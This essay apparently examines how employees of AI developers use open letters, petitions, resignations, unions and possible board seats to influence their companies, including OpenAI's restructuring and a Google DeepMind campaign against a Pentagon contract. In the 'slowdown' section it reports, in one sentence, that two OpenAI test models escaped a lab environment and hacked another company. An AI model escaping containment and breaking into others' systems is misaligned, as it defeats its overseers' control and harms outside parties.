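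In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 other experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, explains that OpenAI needed both officials' approval for a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The signers wanted the officials to halt the plan and keep the nonprofit in charge.

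The former employees got their way on control. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and it still is. They don't deserve all the credit, because Musk was already suing and a coalition of Californian charities and labour groups had also lobbied the attorney general. But they chose well in appealing to officials who could withhold approval of the restructuring. Those officials had a lot of bargaining power because OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment.

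The signers had less to fear than people still working at AI companies, since OpenAI could no longer fire them. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

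A staff director could have read the restructuring plan early and argued against it at board meetings, but would have had to keep it secret. The former employees probably knew less about the plan, but they could object directly to the officials who had to approve it.

### A slowdown for everyone

In a letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to stop work, as Notebookcheck notes. They feared that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast to control. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked into another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies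 are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI, so their employees risked little by signing it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

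The signers said they wanted coordinated action because competition discourages any one developer from slowing down. A small calculation shows how much difference this makes to an employee with shares. Let *E* be the value of her stake, and let *B* be what avoiding an AI disaster is worth to her in money. If her company slows down alone, she loses a fraction *a* of the stake, and the probability of disaster falls by *r*. She is in favour if

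*rB* > *aE*.

A rule that binds *n* similar companies reduces the probability by about *nr*. It costs her a smaller fraction of the stake, *b*, because no competitor gets ahead. She favours the rule if

*nrB* > *bE*.

Suppose her stake is $10 million. Slowing down alone would cost her 10 percent of it and reduce the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A rule for four companies would cost her 2 percent and reduce the probability by 0.4 points. She supports slowing down alone only if avoiding the disaster is worth more than $1 billion to her, but she supports the rule if it is worth more than $50 million, a twentieth as much.

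Signing a letter is an even smaller sacrifice than living under the rule, because one more signature hardly affects whether governments act. So although the letter is good evidence that many AI staff are worried, it does little to show that they would vote to hold back their own company's model while competitors released theirs.

Staff directors could still use this support. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started another AI company, wrote beside his signature that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. A staff director could propose, for example, that the company promise to slow down if its main competitors do the same. Such a promise costs shareholders nothing until the others accept it, so it might win a majority on a board that would refuse to slow down alone.

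### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

Google's staff have more experience of opposing their employer than most. In 2018 many of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google did not renew it. Google also promised that year not to build AI for weapons. Later protests were less effective. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with Israel. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

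A year later the Pentagon pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to get Google to refuse too. He describes the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

Turner didn't expect Google to care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. He thought a few people who are very hard to replace drive AI research, so he concentrated on one of them, chief scientist Jeff Dean. Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the New York Times reported that their signatures made some Pentagon officials more wary of relying on Google.

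Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of rules for government contracts. The rules would have created a seven-person review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, that could delay a contract by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never heard what they thought of it.

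In late April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google's AI might otherwise do harm "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", Common Dreams reported. Google signed the deal within days. Turner says the deal's language against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is not binding. Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

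A staff director at Alphabet would have faced the problem the letter describes, because even a director who can inspect the company's records can't find out how the military uses a model on its own classified computers. The best time to object would have been before the contract was signed, and the director could have done so only if it came to the board.

Turner's dispute with Hassabis is also relevant to board seats. DeepMind's founders once tried and failed to gain more independence from Google under a separate board. Hassabis has since argued that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he can achieve more through trust and a seat at the table. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat throughout the negotiations and got no binding limits. According to Turner, Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, reaches the same conclusion in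 his essay "Trust is not Governance".

Both men have a point. Staff directors would come under the same pressure in a crisis as any other board member, as Hassabis fears. But his own seat gives him no vote that Pichai has to count. A staff director would have such a vote, though two of them would not have stopped this contract if the other directors wanted it.

### How far staff will go for strangers

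The campaign at Google is some of the best evidence that AI staff will organise to protect people outside their company. Those who took part had little to gain and knew they could lose their jobs, as 50 people had in 2024. The campaign is weaker evidence of how staff would vote on a flagship model. Refusing military work costs employees with Alphabet shares very little, but a long delay to Gemini, Google's main AI model, might cost them a good deal. The $10 billion Pentagon contract that Google withdrew from bidding for in 2018 was worth less than a tenth of the $109.9 billion in revenue that Alphabet reported for a single quarter in 2026.

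Staff have also been more willing to sign petitions about their own jobs. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, about seven times as many as signed the letter to Pichai. The comparison is rough, since the two petitions may have reached different people, and only a small share of Google's well over 150,000 employees signed even the larger one. But it fits the German evidence that worker directors put most of their effort into protecting jobs.

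### Who is left to vote

Turner resigned after Google signed the contract. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay in July. He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Dean had left Google by early August, but he has not publicly linked his departure to the contract.

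Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, took longer to leave. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned in October and sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. The company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. In November other employees were still complaining about the restrictions, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, and the military contracts remained in force.

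Resignations like these can attract attention, but they also remove from the workforce the people most likely to vote for caution. Suppose a fraction *d* of the staff oppose the company's plans. A fraction *ℓ* of those opponents resign, and the company replaces them with new employees, of whom a fraction *h* are opponents. The opponents' new share of the staff is

*d*[1 − *ℓ*(1 − *h*)].

If 30 percent of the staff are opponents, a third of them resign, and a tenth of their replacements share their view, the opponents' share falls to 21 percent. If staff elect three directors by proportional representation, any group with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of a seat, so the opponents would have had a director before the resignations but might not afterwards.

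Two or three resignations at DeepMind are far too few to make its staff electorate much less critical of management. The danger is greater where many safety researchers have left over several years, as at OpenAI. Hiring can have the same effect, because people who think a company is reckless seldom apply to work there. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to its chief executive. A competitor's employee is not the most reliable source, but a company that recruits people who believe in its mission will probably get voters who trust its management.

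Board seats might also persuade some critics to stay. Liguori had helped to organise a union before she left, and Turner thinks he would have stayed at least a few more months if Google had refused the deal. A critic who could stand for election, or vote for someone who shared her concerns, would have one more reason to stay. If the rules let staff elect outsiders, as the American bills would, they could choose a former colleague who had resigned in protest and knew the company well.

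### The DeepMind union

Some of Liguori's former colleagues are seeking a formal right to back up their objections. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with their union. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 percent were in favour. Only union members took part, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*.

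The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. An employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* says the organisers also want assurances about redundancies caused by automation. The published demands do not include board seats.

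On 19 May DeepMind refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union (CWU)'s *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The talks failed, and on 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would be covered. Steinhorn gives the number as 1,200. Staff had not yet voted when she wrote on 1 December.

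If the ballot goes ahead, the union needs more votes for recognition than against it. The organisers hope that over half the staff will take part. With 1,200 people entitled to vote and 601 voting, 301 votes would be enough, or about a quarter of the workforce. A win on that scale would oblige Google to negotiate but would give the union little leverage, since most of the staff might ignore a call to strike.

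The committee may first have to decide which staff the union would represent. It was already doing this for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, after the two sides failed to agree about managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). At DeepMind, a similar dispute could decide whether senior researchers, whose departure would hurt Google most, get a vote.

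A bigger obstacle is the limited range of subjects the union could negotiate. DeepMind argues that bargaining would cover holiday pay and hours, not which contracts or technologies its staff work on. British law largely supports this. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. Even if the union won its ballot, it could therefore have no legal way to make Google discuss its work with the Pentagon.

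Google could still agree to discuss it if refusing seemed likely to do the company more harm. The organisers have considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop making major improvements to Gemini but continue with minor updates so that managers would not notice. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs for years. A union may therefore get more from the company than the law requires, but only while its members are hard to replace.

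### When AI does the research

Lovely thinks this power will not last. AI researchers are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and if they succeed, their employers will be able to buy computer chips instead of hiring people. He argues that staff should use their power while they still have it. DeepMind's organisers gave Steinhorn the same reason for forming a union now.

Suppose a developer's research progress is worth $500 million a week, half its researchers go on strike, and progress slows in proportion to the work they would have done. The strike costs the company $200 million a week if AI does 20 percent of the research, but only $25 million a week if AI does 90 percent.

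But progress might not slow in proportion. If people still had to choose the experiments and check the results, the AI systems might soon run out of useful work during a strike, and a small group of researchers could halt the whole company. Automation might therefore increase a few people's power before it reduces everyone's. This would make Turner's strategy of persuading one or two stars more promising and a mass petition less so. It would also make dissenters easier to buy off, because the fewer people a company needs, the more it can afford to pay each of them. Turner worried that Google could break up a group of senior staff by offering some of them $15 million to stay.

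A right to refuse work would also weaken if AI let companies run projects with fewer staff. Suppose 50 people at a company could do a military project that needs 20. The project stops only if more than 30 refuse. If AI reduces the number needed to five, more than 45 must refuse, and the company can probably find five willing people.

### A union contract or a board seat

Staff who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to use it now to win a right that will outlast it. The table compares what DeepMind's staff could get from a union contract with what staff directors would have on a developer's board.

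| | Union contract at DeepMind | Staff directors |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Pay, hours and holidays, plus anything Google agrees to add | Anything that comes to the board |
| Who can use it | Every employee it covers | Only the directors |
| How it could stop a project | Enough staff refuse to work on it, if Google grants that right | Staff directors win over enough of the others |
| Freedom to speak | The union can campaign in public | Directors must keep the board's secrets |
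| If staff become easy to replace | The union can demand less in the next negotiation | The directors keep their votes |

A contract is better at protecting someone like Liguori. British courts do not usually enforce collective agreements, but they do enforce employees' individual contracts, which can include terms from those agreements. An engineer whose contract gave her the right to refuse weapons work could do so and keep her job, whatever the board had decided, though a willing colleague could still take her place.

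Staff directors are better placed than unions to influence the release of a model, especially in the United States, where unions probably have no right to bargain over it. But DeepMind's staff could get board seats only if Alphabet's founders agreed, and a ballot of 1,200 people in London gives the founders little reason to agree.

Staff could also pursue both board representation and a union. A union can protect a staff director from retaliation, collect complaints from people too nervous to approach the board, and campaign in public when the director has to stay silent. Organising in Britain is becoming easier. A new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

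Board seats would also give staff less influence if AI replaced most researchers. Other directors listen to staff directors partly because they don't want to offend employees who might leave, and they would worry less about that. Staff directors would still have votes and access to information, which might matter more once fewer people in the company understood what its systems were doing.

Even the board seats might disappear if the law tied them to the size of the workforce, as German law does. A developer that automated most of its research could fall below the German thresholds while becoming richer and more dangerous. Warren's bill would avoid this because its threshold is based on a company's receipts instead of its headcount.
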